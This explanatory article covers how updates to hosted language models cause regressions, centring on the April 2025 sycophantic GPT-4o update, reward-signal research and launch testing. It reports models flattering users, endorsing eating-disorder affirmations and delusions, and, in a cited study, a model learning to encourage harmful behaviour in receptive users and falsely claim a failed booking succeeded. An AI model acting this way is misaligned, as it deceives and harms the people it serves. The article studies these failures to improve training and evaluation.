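# Updates to hosted language models that made answers worse for users: how they happened, why testing missed them and how they were reversed

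## How one hosted model serves all its users, and what an update can change

A hosted language model runs on machines that a company owns or rents. People use it over the internet, through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API, the interface by which other programs send it requests. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both work this way. Because users hold no copy of the model, the company can replace it, rewrite the code that runs it or reword the instructions the company gives it, and the next answer comes from the changed service. Companies often make such changes to improve answers or speed them up. Sometimes a change causes a regression, meaning that the service answers worse than before on something that matters.

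### From a typed question to an answer

A user's question first goes to the harness, the program around the model that builds its input, keeps the conversation history and runs tools such as web search. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, handles a request. When a programmer asks for a diagram in a project's documentation, Codex puts a lot of text ahead of the request: descriptions of the tools the model may call, rules about which folders it may write to, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder. It sends all of this to OpenAI's API, where the server adds its own system message and arranges everything into a single sequence, the prompt. Instructions that the provider places before every conversation, and that most users never see, are called the system prompt.

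Each time the programmer sends a new message, Codex resends the entire conversation, including earlier tool calls, so the prompt grows with every turn. Each model has a context window, which limits how much text one request can involve. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, and the model cannot use anything Codex leaves out.

A router then decides which model or which machines will handle the prompt. In ChatGPT, a router can pick the model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 arrived in August 2025 as a single "auto-switching system", and OpenAI was soon also using the router to send messages that showed signs of acute distress to particular models. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), so its routing involves picking machines. In August 2025, according to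 Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), it had separate pools of servers for ordinary prompts and for prompts of up to a million tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and produces.

The chosen servers hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Claude's weights do not fit on a single chip, so Anthropic splits each model across tens of chips or more. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. The server converts the prompt into tokens, each with its own number, and the model uses these to compute a probability for every possible next token. Sampling code then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

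Anthropic's sampling code first drops the least likely tokens using a rule called top-p. It ranks the candidates and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities reach a combined threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.095 and 0.005, and the threshold is 0.99. The first three add up to 0.995, so the code drops the fourth and samples from the other three. The server adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, which is why replies appear on the screen piece by piece and why one bad choice can spoil the sentences that follow it.

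Sometimes the model outputs a request to run a tool. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Bolin points out that an assistant like Codex can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it answers the user.

### What the provider can change

The deepest change an update can make is to the model's weights. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to it under the same name over the following year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, first by teaching it to imitate good answers and then by using rewards.

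The provider can also rewrite the inference code without changing the weights. According to a 3 February 2026 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers, GPT-5.2 ran about 40% faster on unchanged weights. Images must first be converted into a form the model can read, and this step can also introduce faults. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who send images to rerun their tests.

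Routing rules are even easier to change. In a post about the troubled launch of GPT-5, reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman mentioned adjustments to the "decision boundary", which determines which model gets each question. If the company adjusts it, the same question can go to a different model the next day.

A provider can change prompts and default settings without a new model and with hardly any new code. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI reworded a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. The most consequential default is probably reasoning effort, which sets how much a model thinks before it answers. In OpenAI's API the default was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium for GPT-5.5. A developer who moved from one of these models to the next without setting the value therefore changed both the model and its reasoning effort.

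Users generally don't have to install anything to get an update, but harnesses are a partial exception. A website's harness runs largely on the provider's side. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, are programs on the user's own computer that include some of their instructions to the model, so changes to those instructions arrive with a new version of the program.

Each of these layers has produced at least one regression. The ChatGPT dates below come from OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), its account of the GPT-4o update and its release notes, except for the GPT-5 router date, which comes from Altman's post. The Claude dates come from the 2025 postmortem (a written account of an incident, its causes and the planned remedies) and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

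| Date of change | Service | Layer changed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February 2024 | ChatGPT | Inference code |
| 24–25 April 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Weights |
| Week before 6 June 2025 | ChatGPT (o4-mini) | Model snapshot |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude (Sonnet 4) | Routing between server pools |
| 7 August 2025 | ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Router that picks the model |
| 25 August 2025 | Claude API, TPU servers | Inference configuration |
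| 25 or 26 August 2025 | Claude API, TPU servers | Sampling code |
| 10 January 2026 | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | Thinking-time settings |
| 4 March 2026 | Claude Code | Default reasoning effort |
| 26 March 2026 | Claude Code | Harness, session history |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Code | System prompt |

### How fast a change spreads, and whom it reaches

The provider of a hosted model can update it for all users without waiting for them to install anything, because every request goes to servers the provider controls. OpenAI started the GPT-4o rollout on a Thursday in April 2025 and finished it the next day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A new system prompt can take effect sooner than new weights because it is only text. OpenAI used one late that Sunday night as a stopgap while it prepared to bring back the earlier model.

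A change can reach all users within hours, but some take longer. Anthropic began deploying a fix for its misrouted requests on 4 September 2025, and the fix did not fully cover its own platform and Google's cloud until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. Providers also delay changes for some users on purpose. When GPT-6 came to ChatGPT's chat tab on 7 October 2026, the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans got it first, and the Free and Go plans got it from the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

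Providers usually take four precautions with updates. An offline evaluation tests a model on a fixed set of prompts before users see it. OpenAI has such sets for mathematics, coding and chat, among others, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. In an A/B test, the provider gives the new version to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. A canary release sends a change to a small share of traffic first. It resembles an A/B test, but its purpose is to find faults before the rest of the traffic follows, rather than to learn which version users prefer. A rollback replaces a release with the version that ran before it. The rollback of the GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, which OpenAI attributed to the need to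 keep the service stable.

Under central control, a fault can still affect only some users. The ChatGPT bug of February 2024 was in code that gave wrong results only in certain GPU configurations. The two Claude faults that arose on TPU servers in late August 2025 affected Anthropic's own API but not customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google. The Claude Code incident of 26 March 2026 put at risk only sessions that a user had left idle for more than an hour. Exposure can also depend on the user's plan. Since October 2026, ChatGPT's chat tab has run GPT-6 Sol on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna on Free and Go, so a bad update to Luna alone would not affect Plus subscribers in that tab.

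The best figures are for Anthropic's routing fault, which affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August 2025. On Amazon's platform the share peaked at 0.18%, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. Yet about 30% of the Claude Code users who were active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of users affected was higher mostly because each user sends many requests. If 1% of requests were misrouted at random, a person who sent 40 of them would have about a one in three chance of being affected at least once.

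The misrouted requests were spread unevenly among users because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that a follow-up message tended to go to the same server as the one before it. One user could therefore get many poor answers in a row while a colleague with the same subscription saw nothing wrong. Even an accurate figure for the share of requests misrouted doesn't show this unevenness.

### Regressions and outages

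An outage is a different kind of failure and much easier to see. OpenAI (2024) reported that ChatGPT had a raised error rate for more than two hours on 17 June 2024, and that most requests failed at one point. Software can count such failures without judging the quality of an answer. OpenAI's API, for instance, returns error code 503 when a model is temporarily overloaded, and the customer's program can wait and try again.

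In a regression, the model's answers get worse, but requests still succeed and text arrives at the usual speed, so counting server errors will not reveal the problem. Retrying may help if the fault is in one pool of servers, but not if it is in the weights, which every copy of the model shares.

The line between outages and worse answers is not perfectly sharp. During the disruption of 19 February 2025, which OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes to a surge of traffic, many users received blank responses. These belong with the outages because software can detect a blank response as easily as an error code. Some reductions in quality are planned. From March 2026, ChatGPT's paying customers who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking got a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, instead. This is a published rule of the product rather than a faulty update. Anthropic says that it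 never lowers the quality of its models because of demand, time of day or server load.

### Moving names and pinned versions

A developer who uses an API names a model in every request. Some names point to the newest version, and the provider redirects them when a newer one comes out. Others are pinned to one version for as long as the provider offers it. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes OpenAI's 2023 explanation for pinning. Most metrics had improved with a new release, but there might be "some tasks where the performance gets worse", and a customer with such a task could request `gpt-4-0314` instead of `gpt-4`.

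OpenAI still offers both. Its name `chat-latest` follows the model in ChatGPT, and was redirected on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other names for products that customers depend on. Anthropic gave similar advice in 2025. It typically moved its short names to a new snapshot within a week of release, and told developers to use the long, dated names in production.

Anthropic's current model names are easy to misread. From the 4.6 generation of Claude onwards, each name is pinned to one snapshot even though it carries no date, as Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains. `claude-sonnet-4-6` always means the same snapshot, while `claude-sonnet-4-5`, an older name that looks nearly identical, points to the most recent dated snapshot.

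Pinning protects a developer against new weights but little else. Anthropic states that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can all change while the pinned name stays the same. It says that when a stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. The three Claude faults of August 2025 were all infrastructure faults, so pinning would not have protected developers from them. In 2023 OpenAI went further and promised to make no changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, but a promise about intended changes cannot rule out a bug in the serving code. Providers also retire pinned names. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a notice of 2 June 2026 to developers using certain older image models, which were due to be removed on 1 December.

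Only developers have this choice. ChatGPT users can at most pick a model from a menu, and the model behind a name can change. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind "GPT-4o", and users who had selected it went on seeing the same name. Retirement also works differently in ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but made no change to the API at that time. A month later it withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT, and existing conversations with them continued automatically on GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4.

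## Training a new version without making it flatter users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people at the expense of the truth or their own interests. OpenAI wrote on 2 May that the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Users posted screenshots of the replies. One Reddit user described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a gag gift, and reported that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and advised putting $30,000 into it. Willison (2025) reproduces a long passage of the reply, which praises the user's planning of production, safety and marketing. Another user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley into three cows and two cats to save a toaster. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ChatGPT replied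 that this was not wrong. ChatGPT also congratulated a user on their self-awareness when they complained that the model had become too flattering.

Some replies could have done harm. According to the same article, Bloomberg reported that a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations in praise of hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. VentureBeat (2025) describes a user who posed as someone with paranoid delusions and was praised for their clarity and self-trust. Several of these users were testing the model with invented stories, and people tend to share the most striking screenshots, so the examples show what the model could produce but not how often. OpenAI's account gives no rate. Some users liked the new personality and, according to Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behaviour, found it creative and even inspiring, particularly for brainstorming.

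### How OpenAI trains an update

OpenAI's post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates ideal answers written by people or by existing models.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scored kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal is weighted relative to the others. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their weights shapes how the finished model behaves, and that it constantly experiments with new signals, each of which "has its quirks".

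Some reward signals come from a preference model. To build one, a company collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, asks people which they prefer, and trains a model to predict their choices. The preference model can then score millions of new answers that no person has read. If the people who made the comparisons slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, the preference model will probably learn that preference too.

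One update can include changes from several teams. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one model and evaluates it for launch. That model may be the first in which all the changes act together.

### OpenAI's explanation

The April 2025 candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It gave details only for the user feedback change, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been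 holding sycophancy in check".

In its first, simpler statement, on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Jang gave a similar account on Reddit, saying that attempts to improve usability can lead to excessive praise if a team puts too much weight on signals such as thumbs-up. She added that OpenAI's earlier efforts to reduce false statements had caused the opposite problem, producing models that hedged compulsively.

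In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI gave what it called an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". The standard way to check this is an ablation, which means retraining the model without one of the changes and comparing the results. OpenAI did not publish an ablation, and it did not say what the primary reward signal measured or how much weight the thumbs signal had.

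Training may not have caused all of the flattery. Willison believes that OpenAI's stopgap system prompt left out an earlier instruction to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. If he is right, some of the flattery came from an instruction that the company could remove without retraining the model.

### How three small changes can add up

An example with invented numbers illustrates OpenAI's explanation. A user shows the model a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank or a flattering answer. The primary reward scores the frank answer 0.40 higher. Three additions to the training each score the flattering answer 0.15 higher. The frank answer still leads by 0.25 with one addition and by 0.10 with two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.05 with all three.

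A bias of 0.15 toward flattering answers is easy to overlook, because it corresponds to people choosing the flattering answer about 54 times in 100. This follows from the formula companies commonly use to turn comparisons into scores, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's.

The effect on the model also depends on how hard the company trains against the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^βr and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β measures the strength of the training. If the model begins by giving each answer half the time, the invented numbers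 lead to these results:

| Additions included | Frank answer's lead | Flattering answers, moderate training (β = 5) | Flattering answers, strong training (β = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 12% | 0.03% |
| One | 0.25 | 22% | 0.7% |
| Two | 0.10 | 38% | 12% |
| All three | −0.05 | 56% | 73% |

Under strong training, a team that tested any one addition by itself would see flattery in fewer than 1% of answers and could reasonably approve it, but the model with the additions combined would flatter in almost three quarters of its answers. Under moderate training, each addition makes the model visibly worse, and combining them causes no such jump. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which pattern is closer to what happened.

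The example also simplifies the changes. Of these, OpenAI described only user feedback as a new reward signal. Fresher data and memory may have worked differently, for instance by changing the examples or prompts that the model trained on, and their effects may not simply add together.

The table shows one case of a general rule that Shapira and colleagues prove. Training increases sycophancy when, among the answers the model would already give to users with false beliefs, the agreeing answers tend to earn higher rewards. For gentle training, this depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. For strong training, the averages can mislead because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the rest. Training also has very little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agrees with a particular false claim at the start.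 In their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its level before this training.

### Do people reward flattery?

OpenAI's explanation depends on users' ratings sometimes favouring agreement. Researchers at Anthropic had evidence of such a preference well before the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to find which features predicted the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors, though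 not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

The researchers then tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It preferred a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually preferred the correction, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. The sycophantic answers were unusually strong because the researchers had generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and kept the one that scored best.

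More recent work at Meta finds a weaker preference for agreeable answers. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers from three collections of human comparisons and separated cases where agreement was appropriate from those where it was not. In the Anthropic crowdworker data that Sharma and colleagues had also used, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

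In Chatbot Arena, however, a public website where people compare chatbots' answers, the more agreeable answer won more often when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by a margin of 23.4 percentage points. In a dataset called Community Alignment, where recruited annotators in five countries made the choices, the more agreeable answer to such claims won less often, by 2.3 points. Like ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up, Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, so they resemble those users more closely than recruited annotators do. This supports OpenAI's suspicion about user feedback more than it supports a general claim that all human feedback teaches flattery.

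Direct evidence on thumbs ratings is limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users tended to rate conversations with Claude favourably when those conversations had the potential to disempower them. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not know how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Two experiments that asked people to choose between chatbots had different results. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants if anything disliked a chatbot that the researchers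 had made more sycophantic than an ordinary one. The results are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people want. If so, a company that keeps making its chatbot more agreeable will eventually annoy its users, as OpenAI did.

### Training directly on users' reactions

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained on ratings that favour agreement, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing a substance, and gave positive ratings to answers that encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned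 to encourage them. In another setting, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking, because the users could not see the error and rated honest reports badly.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and behaved properly with the others. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. When another model filtered out conversations with lies about bookings, the assistant learned to talk users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no difference between the retrained model and the original.

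The study supports OpenAI's view that thumbs ratings can push a model towards harmful agreement, but it doesn't closely match the rest of OpenAI's explanation. Ratings were the study's main training objective, whereas OpenAI used them as one signal among several, and the researchers wrote the simulated users' preferences themselves. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was also obvious to many ordinary users, not just a vulnerable few.

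Meta carried out a closer test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues built a reward from the heart reactions people leave on answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers get a heart, so they collected a million labelled examples in which hearts made up 10%, and trained a model to predict which answers would receive one. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one, which reduced helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%.

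Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. Heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. Scores on the researchers' own measures of helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The clearest difference they saw in the answers was a "more positive and bubbly" tone. If they optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which earn hearts without helping anyone. The heart reward also tended to give refusals lower scores even when refusing was right, and filtering the training data barely helped.

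Han and colleagues' results are the best public evidence for the part of OpenAI's explanation that concerns the thumbs signal. The added reward drew on real users and was one of several, and it weakened the other rewards while users' reactions improved. A modest weight did limited damage, so a change like this could look fine when a team tests it alone. But they did not measure sycophancy, and because they varied only one addition, their results cannot show whether three changes that are harmless alone become harmful together.

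Rewards other than user ratings can also make a model more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with scores from an automated judge, which followed written instructions to reward qualities such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. The instructions did not mention sycophancy, but some told the judge to reward answers that validated the user's views. The researchers compared 20 such instructions with versions that rewarded the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained for the desirable quality agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of answers, against 36.9% for those trained for the opposite. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps. The researchers had deliberately picked qualities likely to encourage agreement, and 20 qualities chosen at random had mixed effects. The result matters for OpenAI because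 its GPT-4o updates focused on similar qualities, personality and helpfulness.

### The possible role of fine-tuning data and memory

OpenAI's account gives little role to the training stages before reinforcement learning, apart from a mention of fresher data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that those stages matter more. They ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The tests check whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it adopts the user's stated opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice.

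After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct answers, which raised OLMo 3's score for adopting users' opinions from 81.8% to 93.5%.

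These findings are a serious objection to blaming human feedback for sycophancy in general, but they do not refute OpenAI's account of one update. GPT-4o was presumably somewhat sycophantic already, and OpenAI was explaining why it suddenly became worse. The open models are also all small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on thumbs ratings from a live product. However, OpenAI's update also included new supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate examples. Those examples could have caused part of the increase, and OpenAI published nothing that separates their effect from that of the rewards.

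Memory is easier to test, because researchers can put information about a user in the prompt and compare the answers. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a broader effect when they gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile that matched the user, directly before a question designed to invite inappropriate agreement. Such agreement rose by 7 points on average and increased in every model, by between 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. The effect was weaker when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The profiles and questions were artificial, so real memories may have less effect. The experiment makes it plausible that memory contributed to the flattery users saw, but it involved no training, so it cannot show what OpenAI's memory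 changes did to the model's weights.

### The goblin habit

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published a much more detailed investigation of a less serious problem. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why OpenAI's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers. While looking into the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI found that the word "goblin" had appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often since the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase did not seem alarming then. It grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed that the word was concentrated among people who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions.

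OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as the words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt.

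OpenAI also described how such a habit can grow from one round of training to the next. The reward makes the word more common, some of the model's answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the word by imitation. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. This bears on the dispute about sycophancy, because a habit found in fine-tuning data may still have come from an earlier model's rewards. OpenAI has not said whether flattery spread in this way before April 2025.

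The company withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause, and employees who tested that model in Codex noticed the references to goblins immediately. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them.

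## Testing a new version and deciding whether to launch it

Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins. A year earlier, some of OpenAI's testers had sensed something wrong with the GPT-4o update before its launch, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good. OpenAI described that decision on 2 May 2025, but it gave no test scores and did not say how many users took part in the A/B test or who made the final decision.

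### The four checks

OpenAI began with offline evaluations, which tested personality and general usefulness as well as skills such as mathematics. The old and new models answer the same prompts, so any difference in their scores isn't caused by the questions. But a fixed set of prompts can only find faults that somebody thought to test for, and it stops being useful once every model passes. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (a published safety report) for an August 2026 ChatGPT update, describes OpenAI's older tests for harmful content as "relatively saturated". OpenAI had therefore added difficult conversations from real use that its existing models still handled badly. In April 2025 the offline evaluations "generally looked good", including the ones that tested behaviour.

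OpenAI's own experts then did spot checks, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". People who know the Model Spec well talk to the new model and judge whether it seems helpful and respectful. The checks are meant to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests miss. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but it had not told these testers to look for it. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and some also said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

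OpenAI described only its safety evaluations as able to block a launch. They mostly tested whether a malicious user could get the model to do direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers to people asking about suicide or health. For its most advanced models, it added tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it had people attack the model to find weaknesses. These tests were not well suited to finding flattery, because a flattered user usually has no bad intentions and is the one who may be harmed. OpenAI also evaluated models for false statements and deception, but used the results more to track its progress than to stop releases. It had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on them emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the process.

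Once a candidate passed the safety checks, OpenAI ran an A/B test with a small number of users. The users who got the new GPT-4o seemed to like it, based on their ratings, choices and patterns of use.

### Favourable numbers against an uneasy judgement

The update had scored well and users were satisfied with it, but some experts disliked how it felt, so OpenAI then had to decide whether to withhold it. OpenAI launched the update, citing the positive signals from users. A week after the rollout, it called this decision "the wrong call".

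The decision to launch was easier to defend beforehand than it looks now. There were few testers, they had not identified sycophancy, and people who know the old version well are likely to find any new personality strange. A company that withheld every update that made someone uneasy would release very few. OpenAI also expected this update to be fairly subtle, and it could return to the earlier version.

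But OpenAI's favourable numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because none of them measured sycophancy. The offline scores would have been about the same whether or not the model flattered people, and the flattery may even have improved the A/B result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious personality fault, and that testers say the model feels off in 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones. After such a complaint, the chance of a serious fault is 25%. If 30% of faulty updates and 70% of sound ones do well in an A/B test, a positive result lowers that chance to 12.5%, and launching is a reasonable bet. But if the faults are mostly kinds of flattery that users enjoy, so that 90% of faulty updates do well and the figure for sound ones stays at 70%, the same result raises the chance to 30%. OpenAI treated users' approval as an answer to the testers'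 concern, but that approval was reassuring only if users tend to dislike the kind of fault the testers had sensed.

OpenAI could also have delayed the launch by a few weeks, which would have been enough time to ask the uneasy testers what bothered them and write a test for it. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone proposed a delay.

### Why an A/B test can reward flattery

An A/B test assigns users to the old or new version at random, so a clear difference between the groups comes from the version and not from the kind of people in each group. The hard part is choosing what to measure. When ChatGPT tells someone that a poor business plan is brilliant, that person may press thumbs-up, prefer the answer to a frank one and return the next day to work on the plan. All three improve the new version's results, but the ratings don't include the loss when the business fails months later.

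People also have trouble noticing that praise is undeserved. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* (2026), a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sided with users in personal dilemmas 49% more often than other people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. A thumbs-up from such a person reflects satisfaction that the flattery has increased.

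Another problem with the April 2025 test was that OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs ratings, which it had also added to the rewards used in training. Successful training raises whatever it rewards, so good ratings in the A/B test were partly a sign that the training had worked and could not independently show that the model had become more useful. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had the same overlap between training and testing, and if Meta had judged the new versions by hearts alone, it would have picked the least helpful one.

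Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. A model retrained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues encouraged harmful behaviour only in a few receptive users. When a model does this, the average rating over all users will hardly change, and any change will probably be upward.

Still, A/B tests do not always favour flattery. Ordinary users turned against the GPT-4o update within days of its release, and in one of the experiments on chatbot choice, people if anything disliked a model that flattered more than usual. OpenAI said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show sycophancy in enough detail. That does not explain why people in the test seemed to like a model that others soon complained about. The flattery may have been pleasant at first and become irritating with repetition, or the complaints may have come from a minority whose ratings had little effect on the average.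 Public screenshots may also have helped people notice a pattern they would have missed on their own.

A/B tests are worth keeping because they are the only one of OpenAI's four checks in which ordinary people ask their own questions. They can reveal that a model refuses too much, ignores instructions or misunderstands a kind of request that nobody put in the offline tests. A thumbs-down is also easier to interpret than a thumbs-up. So a company can reasonably stop a launch because of bad A/B results without treating good results as proof that the model is free of problems the test can't measure.

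Online experiments can also measure more than approval. By August 2026 OpenAI was using them to look for undesirable answers in conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. The results soon contradicted those of an offline test, in which another model plays a troubled or manipulative user over a long conversation and OpenAI measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its policies. In conversations about self-harm, OpenAI found that this share fell from 96.7% with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 90.1% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of messages that broke the policies tripled. OpenAI called the difference statistically significant, but the online experiments showed no increase in such answers. OpenAI launched the model, said that it would keep monitoring it, and promised to investigate the disagreement.

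In August, as in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a good result from real users than to a warning from another check. It had better reasons this time, because the online experiment measured the behaviour in question rather than user satisfaction, and the offline test used deliberately difficult conversations that are a poor guide to ordinary traffic. But conversations about self-harm are a small share of ChatGPT use, so a limited online experiment might include too few to show even a large change. OpenAI published no figures from the experiment, so nobody outside the company can check whether it included enough.

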